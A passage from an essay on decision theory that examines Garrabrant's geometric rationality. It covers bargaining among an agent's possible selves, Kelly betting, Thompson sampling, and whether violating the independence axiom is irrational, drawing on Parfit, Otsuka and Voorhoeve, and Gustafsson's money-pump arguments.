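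The coalition does well partly because multiplying probabilities concentrates them on outcomes its members agree on. The gain also depends on the starting point, where each agent draws outcomes at random from its own distribution. An agent that maximised its utility would choose the favourite every time and get about −0.22 without a partner. Because the model's utilities are logarithms, multiplying the probabilities amounts to adding the utilities within each outcome, as Harsanyi recommended, so the model doesn't support multiplying utilities.

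Maximising a sum can also be defended against Ngo's complaint that it gives one party all the cake. Suppose Ann and Ben value cake in proportion to its size and share a budget that will buy ten cakes for one of them but only five for the other. They don't yet know whose cakes will be cheap, but the chances are equal. If they agree to spend everything on whoever's cakes turn out to be cheap, each expects five cakes. If they agree to split the budget evenly, each expects 3.75. Both should prefer the first arrangement, which also gives the higher product of expected utilities, 25 compared with about 14. But if they maximise the product only after learning that Ben's cakes are the cheap ones, they will split the budget evenly.

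## Can an agent bargain with its versions in other possible worlds?

Ann and Ben do better if they settle on a plan before learning whose cakes are cheap. Garrabrant sets a similar problem for a single agent that hasn't yet learned what kind of world it is in. The agent wants to save the world, with a weight of 2/3, and to play video games, with a weight of 1/3. It is equally likely to be in any of five kinds of world, and an hour spent saving the world does i times as much good in world i as in world 1. A policy sets the fraction pᵢ of its time that the agent spends saving the world if it is in world i, and the agent spends the rest playing games.

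### Five worlds

Suppose first that the wish to play games is a single party, which values only the total time spent playing across the five worlds. With fallbacks of zero, the weighted product is

(p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅)^(2/3) × (5 − p₁ − p₂ − p₃ − p₄ − p₅)^(1/3).

Moving an hour of play from world 5 to world 1 raises the first factor and leaves the second unchanged, so the agent should play where its efforts matter least. The product is highest when the agent spends all its time playing in worlds 1 and 2 and none in worlds 3, 4 and 5.

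Garrabrant thinks this misdescribes the wish to play. A preference is local if it concerns only the world its holder is in, and non-local if it also concerns what happens in other possible worlds. Someone may care about saving every world she might have been in, but if she is in world 5, she gets nothing from the games she would have played in world 1. Garrabrant therefore replaces the single gaming party with five, one for each world, with a weight of 1/15 each. The product becomes

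(p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅)^(10/15) × [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)]^(1/15),

and the best policy is now pᵢ = (i − 1)/i.

To prove this, write S for p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅. Multiplying each factor (1 − pᵢ) by the constant 10i doesn't change which policy is best. The score is then the geometric average of fifteen numbers, namely S repeated ten times and 10i(1 − pᵢ) once for each world. Their sum is

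10S + 10(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) − 10S = 150

under every policy, so their arithmetic average is always 10. Their geometric average can't exceed 10, and equals 10 only if all fifteen numbers do. That requires 10i(1 − pᵢ) = 10, which gives pᵢ = (i − 1)/i. S is then 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, as required.

The table gives the share of time spent saving the world under both policies, and under a third policy, in which the two interests bargain separately in each world. S measures useful effort, counting an hour in world i as i hours.

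| | One gaming party | Five gaming parties | Separate bargains |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| World 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| World 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| World 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| World 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| Useful effort | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Average share of time for games | 40% | 46% | 33% |

With five gaming parties, no version of the agent has to give up all its games for the sake of versions in other worlds. This reduces the useful effort by a sixth. The agent in world 1 still does nothing to save the world, but Garrabrant does not see this as exploitation, because effort elsewhere better serves a non-local wish to save the world. If that wish were local too, the differences in effectiveness would cancel out and the agent would spend two thirds of its time saving the world wherever it was.

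Garrabrant supports the split by saying that the part that wants to play would, before learning which world it was in, accept fewer games in total to have them spread evenly across worlds. But diminishing returns would also explain this. If a single gaming party's benefit in each world is the square root of the time spent playing, the best policy has the agent play in every world, for between all of its time in world 1 and about 6 per cent in world 5. So someone can want a little leisure in every world without thinking of her possible selves as separate parties.

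### Sharing money among possible selves

Garrabrant defends Kelly betting in the same way. Suppose you have $100 and can bet at even odds on a coin that you think has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads. Staking everything on heads would maximise your expected wealth but leave the version of you who sees tails with nothing. Garrabrant suggests regarding that version as the rightful owner of $40 and the heads version as the rightful owner of $60. If each bets its share on its own world, the bets partly cancel, leaving the Kelly stake of $20 on heads. You then finish with $120 if the coin lands heads and $80 if it lands tails. Unlike the growth argument, this one applies even if you bet only once.

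The same division reproduces Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Give each hypothesis h a share wₕ of the money and bet that share in proportion to the probabilities h assigns to the outcomes. After outcome o, at fair odds, its new share is

wₕPₕ(o) / Σₖ wₖPₖ(o),

which is also h's new probability by Bayes' rule. In Garrabrant's illustration, a friend with $100 of her own gives tails a 90 per cent chance, so she bets a net $80 on tails while you bet $20 on heads. A third person has $200 and thinks you and your friend are equally likely to be right. She gives tails a 65 per cent chance and bets $60 on it, which is exactly what the two of you bet on balance. The coin lands heads. You now have $120 and your friend has $20, a ratio of six to one. The third person should also now consider you six times as likely to be right, because you gave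 heads a 60 per cent chance and your friend gave it 10 per cent. On the next toss she bets $8 on heads, and so, on balance, do the two of you.

If everyone had bet everything on the side they thought likelier, the third person would have put $200 on tails, while your bet and your friend's would have cancelled out. Proportional betting avoids the dependence on grouping that affected the bargains between teams. Demski makes a related argument in *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, using a theorem by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. When parties with different beliefs agree on a Pareto optimal policy, the policy gives more weight over time to those whose beliefs predict events better. Demski interprets this as the parties betting their influence over later decisions.

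When the odds are unfair, the possible selves have something to bargain about. Suppose a winning bet pays only 95 cents for each dollar staked. Betting $60 on heads and $40 on tails would leave you with $117 or $78, and you could do better in both cases by making a single smaller bet on heads. Garrabrant lets the two versions settle the size of this bet by Nash bargaining, with a zero point of no money and with utility linear in money. Maximising

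(100 + 0.95x)^0.6 × (100 − x)^0.4

gives the Kelly stake, x = $17.89. The heads version still finishes with $117, while the tails version gets $82.11, so the whole gain from dropping the wasteful bets goes to the tails version. If the two separate bets were the fallback, as they would be for two people who could each bet alone, the bargain would set the stake at about $20.36 and both would gain. Garrabrant's argument thus yields the Kelly stake only if failing to agree would leave both versions penniless.

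It also requires each version to value money linearly. If your utility is roughly the logarithm of your wealth, a bargain among your possible selves maximises something close to the expected logarithm of the logarithm of your wealth, so you bet less than under the Kelly criterion. Garrabrant is wary of going that far, though he doesn't think it entirely crazy.

### Sharing out actions

Thompson sampling divides an agent's actions as the Kelly bettor divides money. The version with slot machines gave each machine an advocate. In *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, Garrabrant instead treats hypotheses about the environment as the parties. Each hypothesis h has a favourite action m(h), the one with the highest expected reward if h is true. The agent chooses how likely to make each action so as to maximise

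∏ₕ P(action = m(h))^wₕ,

where wₕ is the current probability of h. The solution is to take each action with the combined probability of the hypotheses that favour it. A one-in-a-million hypothesis therefore controls one action in a million, however large a reward it predicts, which protects the agent from most Pascal's muggings.

Garrabrant compares Thompson sampling with maximising expected reward and with a vote in which the action favoured by the greatest total probability wins. Suppose a false hypothesis agrees with the truth except for predicting that wolves will eat anyone who takes a certain action. If the hypothesis starts with a high enough probability, an agent using either of the other rules will never take the action and so never learn that there are no wolves, whereas an agent using Thompson sampling will eventually try it. Adding random experiments to the other rules, and making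 them rarer over time, doesn't fully solve the problem. If the agent experiments on day n with probability 1/n, and the hypothesis predicts wolves only on days that are powers of two, the agent may never experiment on one of those days. Garrabrant sketches an argument that Thompson sampling avoids this problem and that the probability of taking the best action approaches 1, provided that the true hypothesis starts with some probability.

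A commenter on the post illustrated a weakness of Thompson sampling with a suitcase that has a six-digit lock. A correct guess is worth 10, a wrong guess 1, and passing 9. Passing is obviously sensible, but every hypothesis about the combination favours entering its own six digits. Thompson sampling therefore keeps guessing, for an average reward of about 1.00001. Garrabrant replied that the rule combines two separate ideas, letting each hypothesis pick a favourite action and multiplying across hypotheses. If the hypotheses bargained directly over reward with a zero point of 0, passing would score 9 and guessing at random about 1, so the agent would pass. But the result of direct bargaining depends on where the zero point is. Thompson sampling has a natural zero point, because a hypothesis scores zero when its favourite action has no chance of being chosen.

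The formula shows that Thompson sampling is equivalent to a bargain, but not that bargaining explains its success. In *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025) write that the exact mechanism by which it balances trying new actions against using known good ones had remained a mystery, unlike that of most other families of such algorithms. With the wolves, an agent has a selfish reason to act on improbable hypotheses now and then, since it will choose better once it knows the truth. This reason disappears on the last day, when there are no later choices to improve. To keep dividing its actions then, the agent would need another reason, such as the idea that its possible selves have claims on it.

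### Are possible selves like separate people?

Garrabrant calls possible selves stakeholders in the agent's decisions and says that betting everything on heads takes money from the tails version for the greater good. We might object in the same way to enriching one person by impoverishing another. Many philosophers think this objection does not apply within a single life, because the person who bears a risk also gets the chance of a benefit.

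*Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (Otsuka and Voorhoeve 2009) gives the best-known argument for this difference. A young woman will soon develop either a very severe impairment or a slight one, with equal probability. Before she knows which, she has to choose between two treatments. One would reduce the very severe impairment to a severe one and do nothing for the slight one. The other would cure the slight impairment and do nothing for the very severe one. Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite survey evidence that people in this position tend to be indifferent between the treatments, and they think someone choosing on her behalf could reasonably be indifferent too. But if we know that some people will develop the very severe impairment and others the slight one, they think we should help those who will be worse off, although the benefits are the same size.

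They argue against the Priority View, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off those people are. They object that the view gives extra weight to the bad outcome even when only one person is involved, as if her possible futures were two different people. The objection applies at least as strongly to Garrabrant, who deliberately divides the person into parties.

In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) answers with a simplified case. Tom is equally likely to be very badly off, at level 10, or very well off, at level 80, and we can't ask him what he would like. Act X would raise him to 20 if he is badly off, and act Y would raise him to 91 if he is well off.

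| | Tom badly off | Tom well off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 80 | 45 |
| X | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Y | 10 | 91 | 50.5 |

Y is slightly better for Tom on average. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think it is reasonable to choose Y if we consider only Tom, whereas Parfit thinks we should choose X.

Parfit then adds a second person, Ted. One of the two is badly off and the other is well off, but we don't know which is which. X would help whoever is badly off, and Y would give a slightly larger benefit to the other. Otsuka agrees that we should do X here. Yet Tom and Ted each have the same prospects that Tom had when he was alone. If we did Y and Tom turned out to be badly off, we could tell him in both cases that Y had been the better gamble for him. Parfit asks why this should satisfy Tom when he is alone but not when Ted is involved.

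One answer is that when two people are involved, X is certain to help someone who is badly off, but when only Tom is involved, it has only a one-half chance of doing so. Parfit replies that if being certain to do more good is enough to make an act right, being likely to do more good should also be enough. If we should save ten lives rather than five when both acts are sure to work, we should do the same when each has an even chance of working. Another answer is that Tom and Ted have competing claims, whereas when only Tom is involved, nobody competes with him. Parfit replies that Tom's complaint could be the same in both cases.

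Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2011), in *Reply to Crisp*, discuss a similar situation in which several people face the risk and nobody knows who will be worse off. They think there is still a decisive case for helping those who turn out worse off, but a weaker one than if we had known who they were. This is because we could have told each person that the other treatment maximised her expected utility. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that the same gamble can be acceptable for each person alone and wrong for all of them together. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the separateness of persons*, agree that gains and losses should have a different moral weight within a life than between lives. They also argue that egalitarians can't explain this difference if they care only about how unequal the outcomes are.

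Other defenders of priority dispute the charge that it ignores the difference between people. *In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter 2012) argues that giving priority to the worse off respects that difference. *Prioritarianism* (Agmon and Hitchens 2019) defends priority as one moral consideration among several, so other considerations can still distinguish between the two kinds of case. *The Priority View* (2018) denies that Otsuka and Voorhoeve have shown any difference between the two kinds of case.

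Parfit's example with Ted is a strong challenge because it shows that "this was a good gamble for you" doesn't always answer a person's complaint. But it gives Garrabrant little support. Parfit would choose X because Tom may be badly off, and this reason doesn't depend on treating Tom's possible versions as separate people with their own claims. Parfit's rule adds up benefits, weighting each by its probability and by how badly off the recipient would be, so for Tom alone it has the form of expected utility and satisfies independence.

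A bargain between the two possible Toms can also lead to a different choice. If each Tom's zero point is level 0, X wins, with a geometric average of 40 against about 30 for Y. If the fallback is doing nothing, X gives the well-off Tom no gain and Y gives the badly-off Tom none, so the product of their gains is zero under either act. Doing X with probability q and Y otherwise gives a product of 10q × 11(1 − q), which is largest when q is 1/2. The bargainers would therefore toss a fair coin, like Dai's two AIs, however low the badly-off Tom's level was and however little X benefited him. It is hard to see why anyone who cared about Tom would toss a coin, since he is only one person and either act already gives him an even chance of a benefit.

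### Versions that never exist

The heads version of the bettor has no further obligation to the tails version once the coin has landed, but in the five-world example the agent has to honour the bargain after learning which world it is in. In world 5 it plays for a fifth of its time, although a bargain within that world alone would have let it play for a third. The version in world 1 plays all the time, but if the agent is in world 5, that version never exists.

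Garrabrant raises this difficulty himself. He describes his solution as the most updateless one because it allows as much trade between worlds as possible. He grants that there could be an argument for playing more, because the parts of the agent in other worlds that care about this one "are not actually here to enforce their preferences", but he finds it hard to imagine a good argument for playing less. His reasoning holds for worlds 4 and 5, but in worlds 1 and 2 removing the absent parties would make the agent play less. The agent there plays all or half of its time only because it counts the work it would do in worlds 4 and 5 towards its wish to save the world. If it considered only its own world, it would play for a third of the time.

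Some moral philosophers think that unrealised possibilities matter. Otsuka (2018), in *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off*, argues that a person's position matters morally both in itself and in comparison with the alternatives that were open to her. He has also described a case with two possible people, only one of whom will ever exist. Giving priority to the worse off easily explains the intuition that one outcome is better than the other, but a concern for equality seems unable to, because the two people never exist together to be compared. O'Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed*, argues that egalitarians can explain this intuition too.

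If they are right, an actual person may have a complaint because a possible life would have gone better than hers. But that complaint is hers, and it doesn't entitle a merely possible person to a share of her money or time.

The absent versions would have a better claim if they were real. Garrabrant sometimes talks about Everett branches, the many coexisting worlds in one interpretation of quantum mechanics. On that interpretation, a quantum coin toss leaves one successor who sees heads and another who sees tails, and sharing between them is more like sharing between two people. But much of an agent's uncertainty isn't of this kind. Someone who doesn't know a lock's combination doesn't have a separate successor for each possible combination.

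An agent can also have a reason to keep the bargain that doesn't depend on the claims of absent versions. Before it learns which world it is in, it can expect the five-party policy to produce the same useful effort as separate bargains and leave an average of 46 per cent of its time for games instead of 33, so it would want to be an agent that keeps such bargains. UDT chooses policies from this earlier point of view, so an agent following it would keep the bargain in world 5 if it valued outcomes as the bargain does. An updateful agent would answer that the promised leisure was in worlds 1 and 2, and that it now knows it is in neither. If it breaks the bargain and plays for a third of its time, it takes nothing from the version in world 1. It sets back only its own wish to save the world, which the bargain gave 80 per cent of its time in world 5 in exchange for none in world 1.

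## Is it a mistake to violate the independence axiom?

An agent that keeps a bargain with absent versions of itself will sometimes do things it wouldn't choose if it were starting afresh. Critics say such an agent can be exploited. Garrabrant answers them with an example about a married couple.

### Atlanta, Boston or California

Alice and Bob are choosing a city to live in for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is strong enough that they would move to Boston if those were the only options. But Bob may soon get a job in California that would let him try to save the world. He would like California far more than either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They think there is an 80 per cent chance that he will get an offer next week, and they will go if he does. Garrabrant thinks they should plan to move to Atlanta if he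 doesn't, because the plan already serves Bob so well if he does.

Garrabrant gives no utilities, so the numbers in this table are only illustrative. The couple's score is the product of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, with equal weights.

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| California | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| California, else Atlanta | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.426 |
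| California, else Boston | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.344 |

The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, but they prefer the plan "California, else Atlanta" to "California, else Boston". Both plans give the same 80 per cent chance of California, so independence requires them to rank the plans in the same order as the two cities.

The ranking changes because the product responds to proportional gains and losses. If California isn't an option, moving to Atlanta instead of Boston multiplies Alice's utility by 2.5 and divides Bob's by 3. If they have an 80 per cent chance of California, the same change raises her expected utility by 30 per cent and lowers his by less than 5 per cent. With these numbers, any chance of California above 1 in 27 reverses the choice.

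### How a trader could profit

Suppose the couple adopt the plan "California, else Atlanta", and the job offer doesn't come. Only Atlanta and Boston are left, and they prefer Boston, so they pay a trader a small fee to switch their house purchase there. They have now carried out "California, else Boston", which they had ranked below their original plan and could have had without paying the fee.

This argument assumes that the couple don't foresee the trader's offers. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* distinguishes myopic choosers, who treat each decision as if it were the only one they will face, from sophisticated choosers, who predict what they will do later and take it into account. Some schemes for exploiting people work only on myopic choosers, but Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives one that also works on sophisticated choosers.

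The couple start with the plan "California, else Atlanta". Before they hear about the job, the trader offers them a contract binding them to this plan, for a small fee payable whatever happens. If they refuse and California falls through, he will offer to exchange Atlanta for Boston. They know they would accept the exchange, so refusing the contract would give them "California, else Boston", which scores 0.344. The contract scores slightly less than 0.426, so they sign it. But they could have had the same plan without the fee by refusing both offers. They would sign even if the fee cost each of them 0.06 units of utility in every outcome, since the contract would still score about 0.35 (0.46 × 0.76).

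Such a couple would also have reason to avoid free information. If they had to choose their second-choice house before hearing about the job, they would pick one in Atlanta. If they heard first, they would pick one in Boston, which they now consider the worse plan. They would therefore rather choose before hearing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the rejection of free information among the standard worries about theories that give up independence.

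The couple are easier to exploit than people who make Allais's choices. Someone with Allais's preferences ranks two pairs of gambles inconsistently, but needn't have a view about the gambles that remain once the shared part is removed. Gustafsson therefore needs a longer series of trades to exploit them, and the extra assumption that it is irrational to prefer a gamble whose equally likely prizes are all worse. Alice and Bob do have a view about Atlanta and Boston on their own, which is all the shorter argument requires.

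Both of Gustafsson's arguments also rely on a premise he calls decision-tree separability, which is that an agent should choose at each point as if the decision problem had started there. Garrabrant's defence of the couple depends on rejecting this premise.

### Keeping to the plan

Garrabrant replies that when California falls through, the couple don't want to switch to Boston. They are updateless, so they still consider the worlds in which they got to California. Bob did very well in those worlds, so he can accept a loss in this one. If California had never been possible, they would have paid to move from Atlanta to Boston. The table compares how three kinds of couple respond to the trader's two offers.

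| | Contract before the news | Exchange if there is no job | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic couple | Refuse | Accept | California, or Boston less a fee |
| Sophisticated couple | Accept | Not offered | California or Atlanta, less a fee either way |
| Updateless couple | Refuse | Refuse | California or Atlanta, with no fee |

The philosopher Edward McClennen had defended similar behaviour under the name "resolute choice". A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and then carries it out, even if she would have chosen differently had she faced the later decision on its own. McClennen thought this was rational because people who can do it fare better, by their own standards, than people who have to pay someone to hold them to their plans.

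Garrabrant asks for more than resolution. He imagines that Alice and Bob accept the job without discussing what to do if it disappears, and that overnight the offer is lost because the money behind it is gone. He thinks they might still move to Atlanta, because they would have chosen that plan if they had considered the possibility in advance. Unlike a resolute chooser, who actually made a decision and often a promise, an updateless chooser in this position can appeal only to a decision she would have made. It is much harder to say what that decision would have been, or why it should bind her.

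Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, offered a different defence. He argued that risks an agent has already run and survived can still matter to what she should do next. He rejected the assumption that she should ignore them, which he called "consequentialism", in a sense that has little to do with the moral theory.

His point applies to Allais's problem. Suppose that, before you choose, someone tells you that your ticket is among the first 34. You now choose between $2,400 for certain and a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500, whichever pair of lotteries you started with. If you planned to play safe in the first case and gamble in the second, and you look only at what lies ahead, you will have to abandon one of those plans. Machina would let you keep both, because in the first case you were never in danger of leaving with nothing, whereas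 in the second you had already faced a 66 per cent chance of it.

It isn't obvious why a danger that has passed should make anyone bolder about the next one. Machina's view is more convincing when the past risk concerns fairness. If the mother with one treat tosses her coin and Abbie wins, Ben might ask for another toss, since his mother has just said she prefers tossing to giving Abbie the treat. If she considered only what lay ahead, she would have to agree after every toss, and neither child would ever get the treat. The natural answer is that Ben has already had his chance.

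The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy highlights a proof by the economist Peter Hammond that anyone who departs from expected utility will be either inconsistent over time or non-consequentialist in Machina's sense. The couple who switch to Boston are inconsistent, and the couple who stay with Atlanta are non-consequentialist. The proof doesn't show that a critic of independence would be irrational to accept one of these consequences.

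Hill (2020) thinks economists have stated the requirement of consistency over time wrongly, and that a better version removes its conflict with theories other than expected utility. On his account, consistency applies only to plans for contingencies the decision-maker has in mind, not to every contingency a theorist could draw on a diagram. This does little to help Alice and Bob in the original case, since they knew the offer might not come and planned for that. It is more relevant to the overnight version, where they had no earlier plan to contradict.

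### Why should Bob lose twice?

When California falls through, Bob is the one who has had bad luck. He has lost the job, and the plan now sends him to the city he likes least. Many people would want to do the reverse and make it up to him.

Economists have found this reaction in a choice about lottery tickets. People could even out two households' chances of a prize by giving one of them all ten blue tickets. When they learned that the winning ticket was blue, most preferred to divide the blue tickets equally between the households, which evened out the chances again. Unlike Garrabrant's couple, they changed their view of what was fair in response to the news.

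One defence of the plan is that Alice's agreement to California was very valuable to Bob. If he gets the better outcome when he is lucky and compensation when he isn't, she bears all the risk. Bob's expected utility under the plan is 0.82, against her 0.52, so he has little reason to complain that the plan as a whole neglected him. But this is a stronger reason to make the agreement than to keep it once Bob can no longer gain. To keep it, the couple would have to care about having treated each other fairly across all the possibilities. They may well care about this, but rationality doesn't require it.

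### Side payments

Another objection is that the couple have overlooked a better deal. Bob could go to Boston if the job fell through and pay Alice for the inconvenience. Suppose that the money raises Alice's utility by four units for every unit Bob loses. Starting from "California, else Boston", Bob gives up 0.035 in expected utility and Alice gains 0.14. Alice ends with 0.54 and Bob with 0.825, both higher than under "California, else Atlanta".

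At a different exchange rate, Alice pays Bob instead. If each unit of utility she gives up gives Bob one unit, the couple should choose Atlanta even when California isn't an option. Alice can give Bob 0.25, leaving her with 0.75 and him with 0.35, which both prefer to Boston. At either rate, the possibility of California no longer changes which city they choose. If the couple can transfer any amount at a constant rate, the option with the highest product of utilities is the one with the highest total at that rate, and maximising a total satisfies independence.

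Garrabrant accepts this, and says that a couple who could make such transfers should maximise the sum and then compensate whoever loses out. He chose a large, lifelong decision because efficient compensation isn't obviously possible there. It is hard to know what Bob could give Alice to make up for decades in the wrong city, and each further gift would probably help less than the last. The objection narrows the cases in which the couple's rule violates independence. Such cases may be rare in business, where money is easy to transfer, but more common within a single person, who can't transfer compensation between, say, a wish to write a novel and a wish to volunteer.

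### Describing the outcomes more fully

Perhaps the couple never violated independence. When they compare the two cities on their own, one outcome is living in Atlanta, but in their plan that outcome becomes living in Atlanta after missing a chance of California. If these are different outcomes, they can have different utilities. The couple can then prefer Boston to Atlanta in ordinary circumstances and Atlanta to Boston after the disappointment, while still maximising expected utility. A trader could not exploit them either, because once California had fallen through, they would still prefer Atlanta to Boston.

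The philosophers Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson have developed this idea systematically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they start from Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which assigns degrees of desirability to propositions, and extend it to propositions about what would have happened otherwise. Someone can then consider winning nothing worse when she could have had a guaranteed prize than when no such prize was available, and this makes Allais's choices consistent. The same method allows for preferences about fairness. In other work, Bradley and Stefánsson add propositions about chances, so that a person can care whether she had an even chance of a prize as well as whether she got it.

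Alice and Bob would also need to record how likely the job offer was, not just that it didn't come. Under their rule, they would have gone to Boston without an offer if its probability had been 3 per cent, and to Atlanta if it had been 80 per cent. A full description of living in Atlanta therefore has to include how likely California was and how much Bob would have liked it. In general, it has to include everything the couple's policy would have given each of them in every other possible world.

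Describing outcomes in this much detail creates two problems. First, independence may no longer rule anything out, since any pattern of choices satisfies it if we distinguish enough outcomes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this with other scientific theories that make predictions only when combined with further assumptions. We usually have separate evidence about what people want, and can use it to test whether they choose accordingly. For example, we could ask Alice and Bob whether they care about fairness before we include it in their utility function.

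The more serious problem is with the method that von Neumann and Morgenstern used to measure utility. To find out how much the mother values handing the treat straight to Abbie, we would ask her about lotteries in which that is one of the prizes. But no such lottery is possible, because if a lottery decided that Abbie got the treat, the mother would not have handed it straight to her. Similarly, "Atlanta after an 80 per cent chance of California" can't be a prize in a lottery that gives California a 10 per cent chance. The axioms assume that we can mix any outcomes in any proportions, so much of the theory built on them no longer applies. That includes the usual proof that rational agents maximise expected utility, which was the main reason for insisting on independence.

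Redescription and updateless choice lead Alice and Bob to the same city and differ only in how they describe the couple. Under updateless choice, the couple value each city on its own but choose by a rule that takes other possible worlds into account. Under redescription, they maximise expected utility as usual, but the value they place on each city depends on those other worlds. The updateless description seems more informative, because it explains the couple's many different attitudes to Atlanta with one formula and six numbers. Anyone who prefers redescription still has to say when the value of what happened can reasonably depend on what might have happened instead.

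### Can a couple have preferences?

Some critics would say that Alice and Bob each have preferences, but that the couple has only a way of making decisions. Groups often use slightly irrational procedures because they are hard to cheat, quick to apply or acceptable to everyone. On this view, maximising the product of their utilities is one such procedure, for which economists already have good names, such as the Nash bargaining solution. These critics would say that calling it a kind of rationality wrongly suggests that it competes with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Critics also cite Harsanyi's theorem as proof that only a weighted sum of utilities counts as a group's preference, but the theorem assumes independence, so it can't settle whether violating independence is a mistake.

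Garrabrant asks how Bob differs from the couple, if he can have preferences and they can't. Bob too has conflicting wishes and some way of deciding among them. Garrabrant used a couple because the wish for fairness is easier to understand there, but he thinks individuals can sensibly treat their own different kinds of preference the same way.

Diamond, whose objection to Harsanyi began much of this debate, was willing to accept the independence axiom for individuals but not for society. In his 1967 example, society has to choose between two policies. The first gives person A a utility of 1 and person B a utility of 0 for certain. The second gives each of them an even chance of being the one who gets 1. If society cares equally about A and B, it is indifferent about which of them gets the 1, so independence requires it to be indifferent between the policies. Diamond preferred the second, because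 it gives B a fair chance. He thought that one person could reasonably care only about the outcome she gets, whereas society also cares about how it makes the choice.

Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal turned Diamond's objection into a theory in 1992. They kept Harsanyi's assumption that each individual maximises expected utility, and replaced independence for society with weaker conditions. One is that if society is indifferent between two lotteries, mixing them 30 to 70 is as good as mixing them 70 to 30. Another is that society prefers to randomise between two equally good options when people disagree about which is better. Society's preferences must then follow a quadratic function of individuals' expected utilities, which can contain products of two utilities but not of three or more.

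With two people and equal weights, the Nash product is such a function. To check the first condition, let the options give utilities (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), and mix them in proportions q and 1 − q. The product is

q²a₁a₂ + (1 − q)²b₁b₂ + q(1 − q)(a₁b₂ + b₁a₂).

If the options tie, a₁a₂ equals b₁b₂, and swapping q with 1 − q leaves the total unchanged. Alice and Bob's rule is therefore a case of a rule that economists had already derived from explicit axioms. With three or more people, the product contains higher-degree terms and generally violates the 30–70 condition, so Epstein and Segal's result doesn't support Garrabrant's rule in general.

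Diamond and his successors make a good case that groups may violate independence. Arguing the same for individuals requires the further claim that a person's wishes or possible selves have something like a right to a fair chance.

### Uncertainty about where you are

Wei Dai raised a different doubt about independence in 2009, based on indexical uncertainty. This is uncertainty about where or when you are in the world, rather than about what the world is like. In his example, someone copies you while you sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you one vaccine and button B another. Button C gives the first vaccine to the original and the second to the copy. You want at least one of you to have a vaccine that works, so you press C, knowing that your copy will reason the same way.

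The usual argument for independence assumes that only one of a lottery's outcomes will happen, but here both rooms exist. Whether you would rather receive the first vaccine depends on what the person in the other room receives, so we can't value each room separately and take an average. We can avoid the problem by assigning utility to the state of the whole world, but then the probability of being in each room doesn't affect the decision.

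In the discussion that followed, Vladimir Nesov suggested that the point applies to every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can cooperate for mutual benefit. Others objected that an agent can't do anything for a world that doesn't exist. Dai's example doesn't settle this, because both of his rooms are real, whereas only one of Alice and Bob's possible futures will happen.

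The couple's case also differs in structure from counterfactual mugging, Nesov's own example. In counterfactual mugging, the agent gets the prize on heads only if it would pay on tails, so the two policies have different results in both worlds and share no third lottery that could be ignored under independence. For Alice and Bob, what happens in California is the same whichever city they would otherwise choose. Only their concern for fairness connects the two possibilities. Being updateless protects them from the trader, but it doesn't give them a reason to care about fairness.

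### Plans that leave everyone worse off

A further objection comes from the debate about priority for the worse off. Ex-ante prioritarianism applies a curved function to each person's expected well-being, so that people with lower expected well-being get extra weight, and then adds up the results. If the function is a logarithm, this ranks options exactly as an equally weighted product of expected utilities does, so an objection to ex-ante prioritarianism in general is also an objection to Garrabrant's rule.

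For example, if Ann and Ben apply the rule to their cake budget only after learning whose cakes are cheap, they will always split the budget evenly, although both would have had better prospects if they had always spent it on the cheaper cakes.

The objection doesn't apply to an agent that chooses a policy at the start and keeps to it. Before Ann and Ben know whose cakes are cheap, always buying the cheaper cakes has the highest product, so following the rule means adopting that policy.

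Keeping to the plan has a drawback, though. Suppose Ann and Ben learn that Ben's cakes are the cheap ones. Ann then gets none and Ben gets ten, whereas an even split would have given her two and a half and Ben five. Anyone drawn to the rule because it protects the worse off will find this uncomfortable. Ben can tell Ann that she had an equal chance of being the lucky one, but the rule would have given her some cakes if they had never planned ahead. A pair who maximised the total number of cakes would also give her none, since ten is more than seven and a half, but they could justify this without appealing to their earlier uncertainty.

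It is also unclear which moment counts as the start. If Ann and Ben's problem begins once they know whose cakes are cheap, the even split looks best. Having each agent judge its policies from the first time it had a choice to make doesn't always work. Suppose that other people spend the budget for Ann and Ben, one if Ann's cakes are cheap and another if Ben's are, and neither had any earlier choice. Both will split it evenly, and Ann and Ben will again have worse prospects than they could have had. Judging policies from the beginning of time would avoid this, but many people might never have existed, and it is unclear what well-being to assign them in the histories where they don't. A single agent whose parties all rely on the same prior doesn't face the problem of two separate decision-makers, but it still needs a reason to judge its policies by that prior rather than an earlier or later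 one.

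## How does Geometric UDT bring bargaining into updateless decision theory?

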